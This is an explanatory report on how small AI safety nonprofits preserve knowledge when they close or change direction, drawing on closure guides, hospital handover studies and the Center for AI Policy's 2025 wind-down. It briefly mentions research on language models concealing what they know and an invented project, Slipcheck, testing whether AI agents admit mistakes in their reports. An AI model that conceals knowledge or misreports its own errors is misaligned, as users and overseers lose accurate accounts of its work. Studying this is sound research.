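# How small AI safety organizations preserve their knowledge when they close or change direction

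## What a small AI safety organization can lose when it closes

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, through technical research, policy work, training and advocacy. AI companies, universities and government institutes do much of this work, and small nonprofits, many only a few years old, do a good part of the rest. These nonprofits often close or change direction at short notice. Their published papers usually remain available, but much of what else the staff learned is lost because they never wrote it down or because nobody kept paying for the account that held the files. Preserving knowledge here means leaving it in a form that someone outside the organization can still use.

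### A typical organization

A 2025 list of 70 technical AI safety groups includes nonprofits, university labs and company teams. More than half have five people or fewer, according to rough estimates taken largely from the groups' own websites. New organizations can be even smaller. When the AI safety incubator Catalyze announced Wiser Human in *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*, the London group, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, had two co-founders and had not decided whether to be a nonprofit.

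Most small nonprofits in the field depend on grants from a handful of foundations, often lasting about a year. The sums are modest. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which researches how to prevent conflict involving powerful AI systems, asked donors for $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026. Some projects are not legal entities and rely on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds their money and takes legal responsibility for them. The Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between scientists from different countries, began that way in 2023. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI sponsored it until it obtained charitable status and could take over its own activities. Closing is harder for a sponsored project because some of its contracts and accounts may belong to the sponsor.

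More money is available for AI safety than in the past. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's big donors are heavily exposed to AI companies, and asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted would have guessed above 10%. Such a crash could end many grants within a few months, and the organizations that might have taken over another's work would be short of money too.

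A mid-year update from ALTER (2026), a small Israeli nonprofit, gives a fair picture of what such an organization produces with its grants. A workshop had accepted its systematic review, and a longer paper that drew on the review was still under peer review. A staff member had written a paper on the economics of AI companies. ALTER had also picked the winner of a research prize and planned to announce it at a conference. Its work with the research institute RAND had just ended, and ALTER expected it to keep informing its thinking. Some of this work is written down, but what ALTER learned from working with RAND is mostly in people's heads.

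### Four kinds of knowledge

A hypothetical nonprofit with five staff tests whether language models conceal what they know. It holds four kinds of knowledge, some much easier to copy than others.

Published results are the easiest thing for a small AI safety organization to preserve. If it has published a paper reporting that its test detected concealment in six out of ten models, anyone can download the paper, and copies will probably survive on other people's machines after the organization closes.

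A closing organization can also lose unpublished records, including failed experiments, drafts, datasets, and the reasons behind decisions. The invented group has a spreadsheet of forty failed runs and a two-page memo on why it abandoned a rival test, which kept flagging honest models as dishonest. These files take minutes to copy, but the group may not be allowed to share them because they could contain a partner's confidential material or personal data. Outsiders may also struggle to understand them, since a column headed "v3 fixed" means nothing to someone who never saw version two. The memo might save the next team months, but journals rarely publish such material and the staff may never think to publish it themselves.

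Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do or judge but have not written down. For example, an engineer can tell from a transcript whether a model is hiding an answer or has misread the question, but might be able to explain only half of the rule they use. People take this knowledge with them when they leave. Others can learn some of it by working alongside them for months, and perhaps a little from a long interview if the interviewer knows what to ask.

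Tacit knowledge may be the hardest kind to replace. MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. The interviews were about hiring, not closures. But what a senior researcher passes on to a junior one is largely tacit, so when a closure pushes a senior researcher out of the field, the field loses that knowledge as well as the person's own work. New funding does not necessarily bring people back. A commenter on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, the announcement by a field-building nonprofit that ran out of funding, wrote that people who do not get paid "tend to quit and move on."

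A small organization can also lose relationships and access when it closes. For example, its director might have an informal agreement with someone at an AI company who lets the group test models before release, and might also hold the only administrator login to the cloud account where the group stores its data. The director can easily pass on the login if somebody remembers to arrange it before the director leaves. The agreement can't be handed over in the same way, because the director can only introduce a successor, and the contact then decides whether to trust that person.

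When an organization closes, people can lose access to the online spaces it ran. In the comments on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, a reader asked whether the AI Alignment Slack, a chat workspace for researchers, would continue. The reply was that nobody needed to shut it down, but that it would be good to find someone else to take ownership. A workspace like that holds years of conversations and costs little to keep, but its survival depends on someone agreeing to look after it.

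Engineers measure this sort of dependence by a project's bus factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would stop it. The invented group's bus factor is one, and would be even if all its papers were in perfect order.

### Closures and pivots

How much of this survives depends partly on how the organization closes. The length of the wind-down, the period between the decision to close and the end of operations, matters most.

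In a deliberate closure, the staff have time to plan. They might have three months of salary left, enough to finish a paper, sort the files and introduce their contacts to someone else. An abrupt closure comes at short notice and usually results from someone else's decision, such as a funder's refusal or a host university's change of policy. For example, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making AI safety grants in February 2022. When FTX collapsed that November, the grants stopped at once, and some recipients faced demands to return money they had already received. Staff facing an abrupt closure look for work first, so the greatest risk is to unpublished records and logins, which they could have saved with a few spare days.

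A pivot is a change of direction in which the organization survives but drops a line of work or a team. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members to other divisions, as Çıtak reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026). OpenAI had dissolved another safety team, Superalignment, in 2024. At a company as large as OpenAI, reassigned staff can at least still answer a colleague's question. In a nonprofit of five, a pivot may mean that three people leave and the other two start on something else.

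A change of direction can be as bad for the abandoned line of work as a closure, and in some ways worse. A closure date prompts people to ask what should happen to the files. After a change of direction, the website stays up and the organization still answers its email, so nobody outside sees a reason to rescue anything. Inside the organization, nobody defends the monthly cost of storing the old project's files. A researcher who writes two years later may find that everyone who understood the work has left. The organization still owns its records and can publish them whenever it likes, but that helps only if someone there has the time and still knows what the records mean. Nobody appears to have measured whether closures or changes of direction lose more knowledge.

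### No sound count of endings

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI safety organizations have closed, and the partial tallies count different things. One public timeline of the field, covering 2005 to June 2026, records 14 closures and changes of direction at ten organizations. Only three of the 14 are closures: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the FTX Future Fund, and OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was never an organization. The 2025 list of 70 technical groups also gives a closing year for three: the Future of Humanity Institute again, a research group at New York University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which still exists but had dropped its technical research. The tallies miss the closures of small organizations, which matter most here. Neither includes AI Safety Support or Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-on-one calls with machine learning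 professionals until June 2025.

Better sources may come. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced a new version of a popular visual directory of the field, mentions a "graveyard" for discontinued projects but gives no total. In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS spent several weeks trying to find every organization in the field and estimate its staff and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's personal account, explains why closures are hard to identify. A great many websites belong to someone who enthusiastically started a project and then did nothing further, so there was never really an organization to close. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a project is inactive. The contractor picked one site as an example and then heard that its owners might be working quietly.

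Research directions that have ended are no easier to count. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of published papers, found that agent foundations, the highly theoretical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. If the total number of safety papers had grown about 29-fold over those years, the number on agent foundations would have stayed the same. Research on understanding the inner workings of models also lost share in the same analysis, from 55.9% to 32.5%, yet that work is plainly thriving. The figures do show where a newcomer is now least likely to find a colleague who remembers the earlier work.

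### Five practices

Published guides to closing a project recommend many measures. Five of them bear directly on knowledge:

- Handover documents are internal papers that staff write for a successor or for whoever takes up the work. A full set is a handover package, and a minimal one is a last-known-state document: a page saying what works, what is broken, where everything is and what a successor must know. They can save unpublished records and the practical side of access, such as who holds which login.
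- Release of code and data makes working materials public, ideally through an archival deposit, which is a copy in a repository built for long-term storage, with a permanent identifier. It saves unpublished records and makes published results easier to check.
- A final report is an account of results that a grantee gives its funder when a grant ends, whether or not anyone publishes it. It can save the reasons for decisions and the story of what failed, if the grantee is candid and the funder lets others read it.
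- Recorded interviews aim at tacit knowledge. An oral history interview is a recorded conversation about past work, made with consent and kept as a source for others.
- Succession planning produces a written arrangement for who takes over which duties and access when a leader leaves. It protects relationships and access, and it can protect tacit knowledge too when the old and new leaders overlap for a while.

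Staff sometimes also write a closing post, a public account of why the organization closed and what it learned. It contains some of the same information as a final report, but it is written for a wider readership and doesn't have to follow a funder's form.

All five methods work better when started early, though a team can still upload a repository on its last afternoon. Succession planning hardly works if it starts late, because a team cannot arrange three months of overlap between two directors once the money has gone.

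### Three tests

Each of these practices sounds sensible, which is a poor guide to whether it is worth a closing team's last weeks. Three questions help.

A practice counts only if a small AI safety organization has done it. Recommendations in guides and promises to release everything soon do not count.

Preserving knowledge takes staff hours and money. A 200-hour task would occupy the entire staff of a five-person nonprofit for a full week. That is manageable in a planned closure while the organization is still paying salaries, but close to impossible when the staff are already applying for other jobs.

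The hardest test to pass is whether anyone later used the result. Good evidence would be a successor who ran the released code, or a funder who made a different decision after reading a report. Downloads and upvotes are weaker evidence because they show only that people looked. The test is hard partly because use leaves few traces. A researcher who reads about a failed approach and avoids it will probably never mention it in print. A lack of recorded use is therefore only weak evidence that a practice failed, but it is no reason to assume the practice worked.

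## What published guides to closing a research project recommend

The guides that deal most directly with closing a research project come from developers of research software, the programs that scientists write for their own work, and from the digital humanities, where scholars publish literary and historical material online. They were written mainly for universities and government laboratories. Much of their advice also fits a small AI safety nonprofit, which likewise produces mostly code, data and notes. However, nearly all of it is based on experience and analogy rather than tests.

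*Closing Time*, a free workshop by Greg Wilson on succession planning, disasters and ending projects, gives the most detailed procedures. Wilson is a programmer and teacher in Toronto who co-founded Software Carpentry, which teaches computing skills to researchers. To gather material, Wilson asked people who had ended a software or scientific project for half an hour of their time, and promised that they could veto anything that mentioned them (*Searching for Closure*). Wilson publishes the workshop notes on a personal website, Third Bit. The workshop first ran online on 12 August 2026, and Wilson then planned to reorganize it because much of the material overlapped (*First Closure Workshop*, Third Bit, 2026).

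### Preparing while the project is healthy

Wilson recommends that teams prepare early because people make worse decisions under stress. Third Bit's *Governance, Assets, and State* starts with an inventory of everything the project owns: code, data, archived discussions, logins, the website and its domain name, and the outside software that the code depends on. For each item, the team asks how a stranger would find and use it if the team disappeared tomorrow, and what to do first if time is short. Wilson then has colleagues compare lists, since most people forget something. They might have missed a half-finished contract, a report owed to a funder or a duty to delete personal data.

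An inventory also shows where one person controls too much. If a single login controls the domain name, or one account pays for ten services, an unexpected departure can lock everyone out. Wilson considers any such point of control a fault if the project could not cope with losing it for 48 hours. Third Bit's *Succession and Endings* recommends a password manager that at least two people can open. Wilson also thinks old mailing lists and discussions are often more valuable than formal documentation, and that a team should export them before a paid service lapses. That advice would apply to a chat workspace like the AI Alignment Slack.

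Wilson's other preparation is a one-page advance directive. In medicine, an advance directive sets out what care a patient wants if they can no longer speak for themselves. The version for a project covers four things:

- the conditions under which the project should shut down
- who has the authority to make that decision
- which assets the team must preserve, and how
- which obligations it must meet before it can call the project closed

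The conditions have to be signals that people can observe. "When funding runs out" is too vague, since a director can always hope for one more grant. A nonprofit of five might write that it will start closing if, on the first of any month, it has less than four months of salaries in the bank and no signed grant agreement. Wilson gives a real example, the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. Apache expects a project to have at least three active people who respond when asked. If they can't get a release out, the foundation begins shutting the project down.

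The page should separate people the team must consult from people who can veto the decision. This matters a good deal for a project with a fiscal sponsor, because the sponsor may hold a veto that nobody has thought about. Workshop participants swap pages, and each looks for a realistic situation that the other's page does not cover, such as a disagreement between two people with vetoes.

Third Bit also advises that a team handing over its work should normally transfer named assets and obligations and leave the legal entity to wind down separately, because a successor who takes over the whole entity also takes on any undiscovered debts or claims. Wilson recommends making the transfer by email, so that there is a record of what went to whom and when.

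### Closing with months to spare

Wilson's *Deliberate Closure* (Third Bit) recommends that a team choosing to close a project first announce that it is stopping work. The team should then invite people it already knows to take over, because a stranger who volunteers to run widely used software may be planning to slip malicious code into it. Wilson considers two to six months enough time between the announcement and the shutdown. During that time, the team should update the project's home page with its main achievements, the current state of the work, the location of the files and the alternatives for users.

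Wilson also recommends that the team write a last-known-state document. The template has five questions, which the example below answers. In Third Bit's *Preserving Your Work*, Wilson adds that the team should record the faults it has grown used to, such as a process that works only because one person knows how to work around its problems. Staff stop noticing these faults after a year or two, so a successor inherits them without warning.

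Wilson suggests that someone from outside the project run exit interviews near the end, asking what should survive rather than what went wrong. Wilson bases this on dignity therapy, in which a person near the end of life talks about what has mattered most and what they want later generations to know. An engineer may well say more when asked what the next team should not have to relearn than when asked to account for a failure. Wilson supports the approach with this medical analogy but has no evidence from closed projects that such interviews recover more knowledge.

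Wilson also advises against writing user tutorials, documenting dependencies exhaustively, adding tests and sorting bug reports. These tasks would make sense before a new release, but a closing project won't have one. Recording the exact version of each dependency is still worthwhile, because old code often fails when the software around it changes.

Other guides recommend doing more. BSSw's *Discontinuing a research software project*, written for scientific programmers by Mark Miller of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recommends a final release, a last security review of the code and, if possible, a publication about how the software works. Miller accepts that a few bullet points in a file called final-status.txt may be all a team can manage, and suggests that sponsors pay for an orderly ending. OpenNews' *Handoffs and Sunsets*, a guide to open-source projects in journalism, estimates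 that shutting a project down properly should take about as much work as starting it. Few closing nonprofits could do that much. Wilson's shorter list is the better starting point for a team whose salaries are about to stop, and Miller's extra steps can follow if money remains.

### A last-known-state document for an invented project

Suppose that three people have spent two years testing whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, admit their mistakes. They call the project Slipcheck. Their grant ends in January 2027 and nobody has agreed to take over. Their answers to Wilson's five questions might look like this:

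> *What does the project do?* Slipcheck gives an AI agent office tasks that contain a trap, such as two files with nearly the same name. Most agents make at least one mistake, and a scoring program checks whether the agent's final report to the user admits it. *What works?* 84 of the 120 tasks run with the one command in the README file. They were last run in full on 3 November 2026, with four models. Ana scored 200 reports by hand, and the program's scores matched hers on 178. *What is broken or incomplete?* The 36 web-browsing tasks have failed since September, when the site they use changed its login page. The scoring program counts vague apologies as admissions. Ana corrected those cases by hand, but nobody fixed the program. Scores from before July 2026 are not comparable with later ones, because the instructions to the agents changed. *Where is everything?* The code, 90 of the tasks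 and their transcripts are in a public archive, with a permanent link in the README. The other 30 tasks are private, because developers could train models on them. Ben's former supervisor holds copies and will share them with researchers who ask. The website goes offline on 31 March 2027. *What must a successor know?* An apology counts only if it names the mistake. Asking agents directly whether they made a mistake is unreliable, because they confessed to errors they had not made. Two of the four models may disappear in 2027, and after that the saved transcripts will be the only record of how they behaved. Ana will answer email until June 2027.

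The lines about failures are probably the most useful. A competent outsider could work out what the code does by reading it, but could not guess that the scores from before July 2026 are not comparable. The note about direct questions might save someone a month.

The rule about apologies is the weakest line. Ana must have met plenty of borderline cases while scoring 200 reports, and one sentence can't explain how she decided them. Ten scored reports with her reasons would help a successor more than a longer rule. Even those wouldn't capture all of her judgment, which is a reason to include the offer to answer email.

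If the team had only an hour, Wilson would have it write a finder's note, which is one paragraph at the top of the archive for someone who finds it years later with no context. The note explains what the material is, what state it was in and what is missing, and gives a contact. For Slipcheck, three sentences and Ana's personal email address would be enough.

### Closing within days

In Third Bit's *On Short Notice*, Wilson advises a team facing an abrupt closure to spend the first few minutes listing every category of thing that needs attention, before dealing with any of them. People under stress tend to focus on the most visible problem, usually the code or the data, and forget whole categories such as logins or legal duties. The team then sorts the tasks into what it must, should, could and won't do. The "must" group is for obligations that carry legal or financial risk. A README and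 a script that runs are enough for a minimum handover.

The team should first pass its logins to a trusted person outside the project, before the host institution cuts off access, because everything else may depend on them. It should save data before code, since raw data is often irreplaceable, while programmers can usually recover or rewrite code. Next, the team puts one public copy of its repository online, however messy. If time remains, it exports the issue tracker, the wiki and the software settings, and writes the finder's note.

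Prioritizing data over code makes particular sense for AI safety research. A group can rerun its code on a new model, but once a company withdraws an old model, nobody outside the company can regenerate that model's transcripts.

The advice to publish at once is riskier. If Slipcheck's private tasks went online, developers could train on them, perhaps by accident, and a good score would then be weak evidence of an agent's honesty. A messy repository may also contain passwords or a partner's confidential material, and deleting it later does not remove copies other people have made. Wilson warns that confidential and personal data carry legal obligations, but someone with two hours left may not read that far. Giving private copies to two trusted outsiders takes about as long as publishing and avoids most of these problems, if the contracts allow it. Logins need the same care, because the group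 probably has no right to share some of them, such as those for early access to an AI company's models.

### Tips for making software outlive a job

Wilson also co-wrote *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job* (Littauer et al., 2025), a guide for researchers who might lose their posts at short notice because of political or financial changes. Its 22 authors had found no existing guide to making research software resilient or phasing it out gracefully.

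The organizers shared a draft, *10 Quick tips for making your code last beyond your current job*, and invited people to add missing points, flag any that didn't belong and find research to support the claims. CURIOSS, a network for university open-source offices, thanked more than 30 contributors in its announcement, *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job*, and described plans for a checklist. Pooling experience can produce sensible advice quickly, but it can't show which tips work. Littauer and colleagues were also worried that they had left out advice they had been lucky enough never to need.

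Some of the tips protect the people preserving the work. The first is to stay within the law. Researchers should find out whether they need permission to publish their code, get it immediately and keep a copy of the email granting it where they can still access it after leaving. Permission given last year may no longer hold, and a new manager may be less sympathetic. Anyone with a new job lined up should make sure the contract gives them the right to share the old work.

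The paper recommends releasing code under a standard open-source license. Code without a license remains under full copyright even if anyone can download it, so a cautious successor may avoid using it. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, while copyleft licenses such as the GPL require people who distribute modified versions to share their changes on the same terms. Creative Commons licenses suit reports and documentation but not code.

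One published guide recommends keeping several copies of a project's files in places that are unlikely to fail together. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, the usual sites for sharing code, are all commercial and under the same legal jurisdiction, and none of them promises permanent storage. The same reasoning applies to choosing who keeps the copies. Two AI safety nonprofits that depend on the same foundation are poor backups for each other because they could lose their funding at the same time.

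The remaining tips in this group are about keeping the work going. Teams are advised to consider threats at four levels (individual members, the leader, the institution and everyone at once), and then to decide whether to end the project, pause it or hand it on. A team that is ending or pausing its project should concentrate on making the work easy to find and cite. A team that is handing it on should write down what the successor will have to learn and do, and be honest about how much work that is. A fiscal sponsor can give software a neutral home, but getting accepted takes a long time, and the copyright may stay with whoever paid for the development.

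### What happened to digital humanities projects

The Endings Project at the University of Victoria in Canada studied what happens to digital work when researchers move on. The question mattered to its team because the university's humanities computing center had worked on more than 200 projects and could not keep maintaining them all. *The Project Endings Interviews* (Comeau, 2023) reports that the team had also briefly reviewed digital projects that Canada's humanities research council funded between 2000 and 2009, and found that many had left no visible digital output.

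The Endings Project team then surveyed researchers through mailing lists in 2017 and 2018, and interviewed 25 of them at length. The survey had 127 participants, but far fewer answered most questions. Of the 71 who answered a question about preservation, 31 had a long-term plan from the start of their funding. Of the 69 who answered a question about maintenance, 18 said the lead researcher was responsible and 13 said nobody was actively maintaining the project. Comeau reports that 38% named a lack of continuing funds as their main obstacle to preservation, and 33% named a lack of expertise or poor technology choices.

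The survey's questions about documentation are the most relevant to handovers. One asked how a new developer, picking up the project in five years, would describe its technical documentation. Of 67 respondents, five expected "extensive, complete and detailed", 42 expected "partial" and 18 expected "fragmentary and inadequate". Respondents were guessing about their own work, and researchers whose projects had vanished were probably less likely to take part, so the true state of documentation may be worse.

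The project's main conclusion is that a team should make its work easy to preserve from the start. In *Introduction to Special Issue*, Holmes, Jenstad and Huculak (2023) recommend that researchers, programmers and librarians agree on how a project will end before they save the first file. They favor static websites, whose plain pages need no database or regular security updates. The University of Victoria's library was able to archive an online edition of the poet Robert Graves's diary because the team had built it as a static site. An AI safety group that shows its results on a live dashboard could follow this advice by also saving them as plain web pages and spreadsheets.

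OpenNews describes how a newspaper lost code that developers had asked to reuse. In 2009 the newspaper, in Asheville, North Carolina, published the Burton Street Project, an award-winning site about a local neighborhood. About a year after the awards, some of its developers asked to reuse the code for another neighborhood. The newspaper was willing, but the developers' circumstances changed and the plan stalled. The code stayed on the newspaper's site despite promises to release it to anyone who asked. By 2014 the original team had left, and a hasty redesign deleted the project and its code. A public copy would have prevented the loss, although it is hard to know whether anyone would have built the second site.

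### Plans that nobody has tested

A team can write a plan that follows all this advice and still be unprepared. Wilson calls a closure plan that nobody has tested a "fantasy document". The term comes from the sociologist Lee Clarke, and Third Bit uses it for plans that reassure regulators and funders but have no relation to what would happen under stress. Wilson's example is a handover file that one person writes in an afternoon and nobody else reads. Slipcheck's page would also be a fantasy document if Ana wrote it alone and never showed it to anyone.

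The remedy is to walk through the plan periodically and check that the people available could carry out each step, though Wilson concedes that this is a lot to hope for. A smaller test would be to give the page to a friend at another organization and ask them to run one task without help. If they get stuck because the README relies on a password that only one team member has, that person can fix the problem before leaving.

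Wilson is equally skeptical of telling people to document everything. Third Bit's *Introduction* calls this an "abstinence solution", one that depends on people doing what they predictably won't do. People would rather get on with their work, and they leave out what seems obvious to them. The same objection applies to Wilson's own templates, but a tired team might finish a page with five questions.

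At the end of the August workshop, participants were still asking how to know when to shut down, what to do as the only person left, and what to prepare when closure is possible but not certain. The last situation is common for a nonprofit waiting to hear about next year's grant. An advance directive helps a little because it sets the trigger for closing beforehand, but the guides offer no good rule for how much time to put into preparing for a closure that may not happen.

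### Evidence from hospitals

Some of the strongest evidence that structured handovers can work comes from medicine, where doctors hand over patients at every shift change. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied nine children's hospital training programs in the United States and Canada. They introduced a method called I-PASS, which gives every handover the same five parts: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions, what might go wrong and what to do about it, and a restatement by the doctor taking over. Doctors also received several hours of training, and senior staff watched them and gave feedback.

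The researchers measured errors across 10,740 admissions, during the six months before the change and the same calendar months afterwards. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Harm that no handover could have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals were just improving overall. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

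The study was a before-and-after comparison, without random assignment or a separate control group. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, but the physicians who classified each incident did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, even though handovers improved at all of them. The hospitals introduced the written template together with training and feedback, so the study can't separate the template's effect from theirs.

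The quality of a handover's paperwork may be a poor guide to its results. A later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), examined 705 electronic handovers between surgical staff. Eight of nine elements of quality were notably better 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions and measured complications did not differ significantly. However, a study of uncommon complications can easily miss a modest benefit.

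These results apply only partly to a closing nonprofit. They offer some evidence that people leave out less when they follow a fixed set of headings, which supports templates like Wilson's. But a hospital doctor hands over to a colleague who is present, repeats the information back and will act on it that night. Doctors also practice the routine constantly, while most staff will close an organization once or twice in their lives. A last-known-state document may go unread for three years, and its eventual reader can't ask anything. The comparison is closest when a successor is already in place. The team can then copy the restatement step by having the successor explain the project back to them before the team leaves.

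It is unclear whether any AI safety organization has used these guides. Wilson describes the August workshop without saying who attended. The software paper dates from May 2025 and the first workshop from 2026, so groups that closed before both, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, could not have used either. A team might also write similar documents without a guide, since a list of logins and a note about what is broken are fairly obvious things to leave behind.

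## Documents left for a successor: the Center for AI Policy, 2025

The Center for AI Policy was a Washington nonprofit that lobbied Congress for laws to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and published policy research to support its case. It ran out of money in 2025. Before leaving, a staff member assembled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar group. Few other AI safety organizations seem to have done this, or at least said so publicly.

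### Two years of work and a month's notice

The Center launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none with political experience. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a public funding appeal in May 2025 that it had never had more than ten full-time staff and had averaged about six. By then the group had held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and published 14 research papers and 122 blog posts. Its eight briefings, on subjects such as AI in education and cybersecurity, had reached more than 150 staffers.

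The Center's most important document was the Responsible AI Act, a model bill that congressional offices could copy or adapt. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to hire private auditors, and would let a small new government office block a system's release if the audit looked inadequate. The Center published a first version in April 2024 and a more Republican-friendly one a year later.

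The group needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, little more than a month's spending. The shortage was a surprise. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure checks after a single half-hour video call, but in 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe gave the group 30 days to raise more money and encouraged staff to look for other jobs. Any money left after the layoffs would cover unused leave, unexpected bills and the operations manager's time to shut the corporation down properly.

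The appeal failed, and in June 2025 the Center laid off most of its staff. A few weeks is much less than the two to six months recommended in Wilson's workshop notes for a planned closure, although the staff knew roughly when their salaries would stop.

The Center for AI Policy survived as a corporation. Its donation page, still online in August 2026, described a small reserve that paid for confidential reviews of important federal bills and for a network of volunteer advocates. Restarting full operations would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000 in all. In a closing post published in September 2025, however, a former research fellow wrote that the group no longer existed.

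The internal documents presumably still belong to the corporation, whose director has offered to return full-time if there is enough funding. A successor who wants to reuse confidential files may therefore need the director's permission as well as a copy from the former fellow.

### What the group left in public

While looking for funding, the director wrote seven long posts, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*. They argue that AI safety donors spend too much on research and too little on advocacy. The intended readers were donors, but much of the material would be more useful to someone starting a new advocacy group.

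A new director could easily repeat approaches that had worked poorly for the Center. For example, Green-Lowe reported that proposing a ban or pause on superintelligence research usually produced blank stares and a quick end to the meeting, while proposing mandatory audits led to invitations to come back. Staffers often asked what some other interest group thought of a proposal, and the Center lost credibility when it had nobody assigned to find out. When it offered lower salaries in 2024, the candidates had serious and obvious problems.

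Another post explains how the Center answered a question staffers kept asking about its bill, which was what government department would run the proposed safety office. The Center talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which seemed a natural home for the office because it writes voluntary technical standards, and learned that they did not want to enforce AI safety rules. It concluded that the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, would have to create a new regulatory office. The post lets a successor learn this quickly, and the director pointed out that nobody would learn it from academic papers.

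The fifth post is the closest thing to a public handover of unfinished work. It lists eleven policy ideas that the director thought nobody had developed far enough for a government or company to adopt, and suggests next steps for each. One would require AI developers to carry insurance. A co-founder of the Center strongly supported the idea, but the group never worked out how much coverage to require, how large the deductible could be or which harms the insurance should cover.

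The Center for AI Policy also documented its draft legislation well. Its *Model Legislation* (2025), a web page still online in March 2026, links to the full bill, a two-page summary, a section-by-section explainer, a cost estimate and a brief on the reasoning behind the bill. The Center invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text. A successor who disagreed with a section could see why the Center had included it before removing it.

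In the March 2026 copy of the page, the group still offered to meet interested people and help them adapt the bill, though nine months earlier it had laid off most of the people who could do this. The contact listed was the director's work email address. Both the page and the address will stop working if nobody renews the domain names. The seven posts are safer because they are on public forums that other organizations run.

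In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the second-to-last issue of the Center's newsletter, Kraus told readers that the newsletter's future was uncertain and hoped to continue similar work independently. The last issue recommended a different newsletter, The Output, according to Reletter's directory page for *AI Policy Weekly*, which lists 78 issues.

### The package of internal documents

In the closing post, the former fellow said that compiling the package of documents was one of their last acts at the Center and that it could help a successor get going faster. They invited interested people to get in touch and promised to try to find a former colleague for any question they could not answer. The post does not give any conditions for sharing the documents. It also does not list them, so the package might contain years of meeting notes and budgets or just a folder of templates.

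The former fellow wrote reports, met few congressional staffers and had little to do with fundraising. They are probably a good person to ask about the Center's research, but a successor who wanted to know how a lobbyist had won over a skeptical office, or what a donor had said before withdrawing, would need to ask someone else. The offer of introductions may therefore be as useful as the files.

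### Private or public

An advocacy group has better reasons than most organizations to keep its records private. Three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills, but Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would seriously breach Washington norms. Publishing the Center's meeting notes would have embarrassed people who had helped it, and lobbyists for AI companies could have used the notes to find out which offices were undecided.

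Sharing files on request avoids much of this. The person holding them can ask who wants them and why, send some and hold back others, and explain anything an outsider wouldn't understand. But a staffer who spoke frankly to the Center in 2024 did not agree to have those remarks passed on to whoever might replace it, so some notes would need the names removed even in a private handover.

This hypothetical table shows one way a closing advocacy group could sort its material. It does not describe what is in the Center's package.

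| Material | Who could have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft bills, explainers and cost estimates | Anyone | The group wrote them for other people to copy |
| Checklists for running a briefing, job descriptions, a sample budget | Anyone, after a quick check for names | They contain few secrets and save a new group time |
| Proposals sent privately to congressional offices | A serious successor, or anyone once the offices agree | Early release could embarrass an office |
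| Notes of meetings with staffers | A serious successor, with names removed unless the staffer agrees | Staffers spoke in confidence |
| Personnel files and donors' private details | Nobody outside the corporation | A successor does not need them, and sharing them could break the law |

On this view, a group that keeps all its files in one private package restricts some of them unnecessarily. The second row is the most wasteful case. A checklist for a congressional briefing could help a dozen small groups, but most of them would never think to ask a stranger for it.

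The larger weakness of the Center's arrangement is that it relies on one person. The former fellow gave a personal email address, which was sensible because a work address could have disappeared with the organization. But people change addresses and lose interest in old jobs, and a new employer might not want them handing out a former employer's papers. If the former fellow can't be reached in 2029, the promised introductions will be unavailable too. Other former staff may well have copies, but the closing post lists no one else to contact.

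A few hours of extra work would have made the arrangement much safer. The former fellow could have named a second person to keep the documents and set a date for publishing whatever was no longer sensitive. A one-page public list of contents would have helped most, because a would-be founder now has to write to a stranger to find out whether the package contains anything they need, and some will not bother.

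### Trust with congressional staffers

The Center aimed to meet most of the staffers responsible for AI policy for half an hour about once a quarter. According to Green-Lowe, senior staff also contacted the Center for advice. A successor could inherit a spreadsheet showing who handled AI in each office, what they had asked and what the Center had promised to send them. This would make a first meeting go better, but the staffer would still be meeting a stranger and would have no particular reason to call that person for advice.

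The spreadsheet would also go out of date quickly, because congressional staffers change jobs often. Some of the offices the Center knew in 2025 will be gone when the Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027. The bill text will probably stay useful for longer.

Green-Lowe also warned that closing would damage the group's relationships with Congress and make it harder for future advocates to be heard. As a director asking for donations, he had an obvious reason to say this, and nobody seems to have checked the claim since. It is plausible, though, because a staffer who spent two years getting to know a group that then closed may be slower to make time for the next one.

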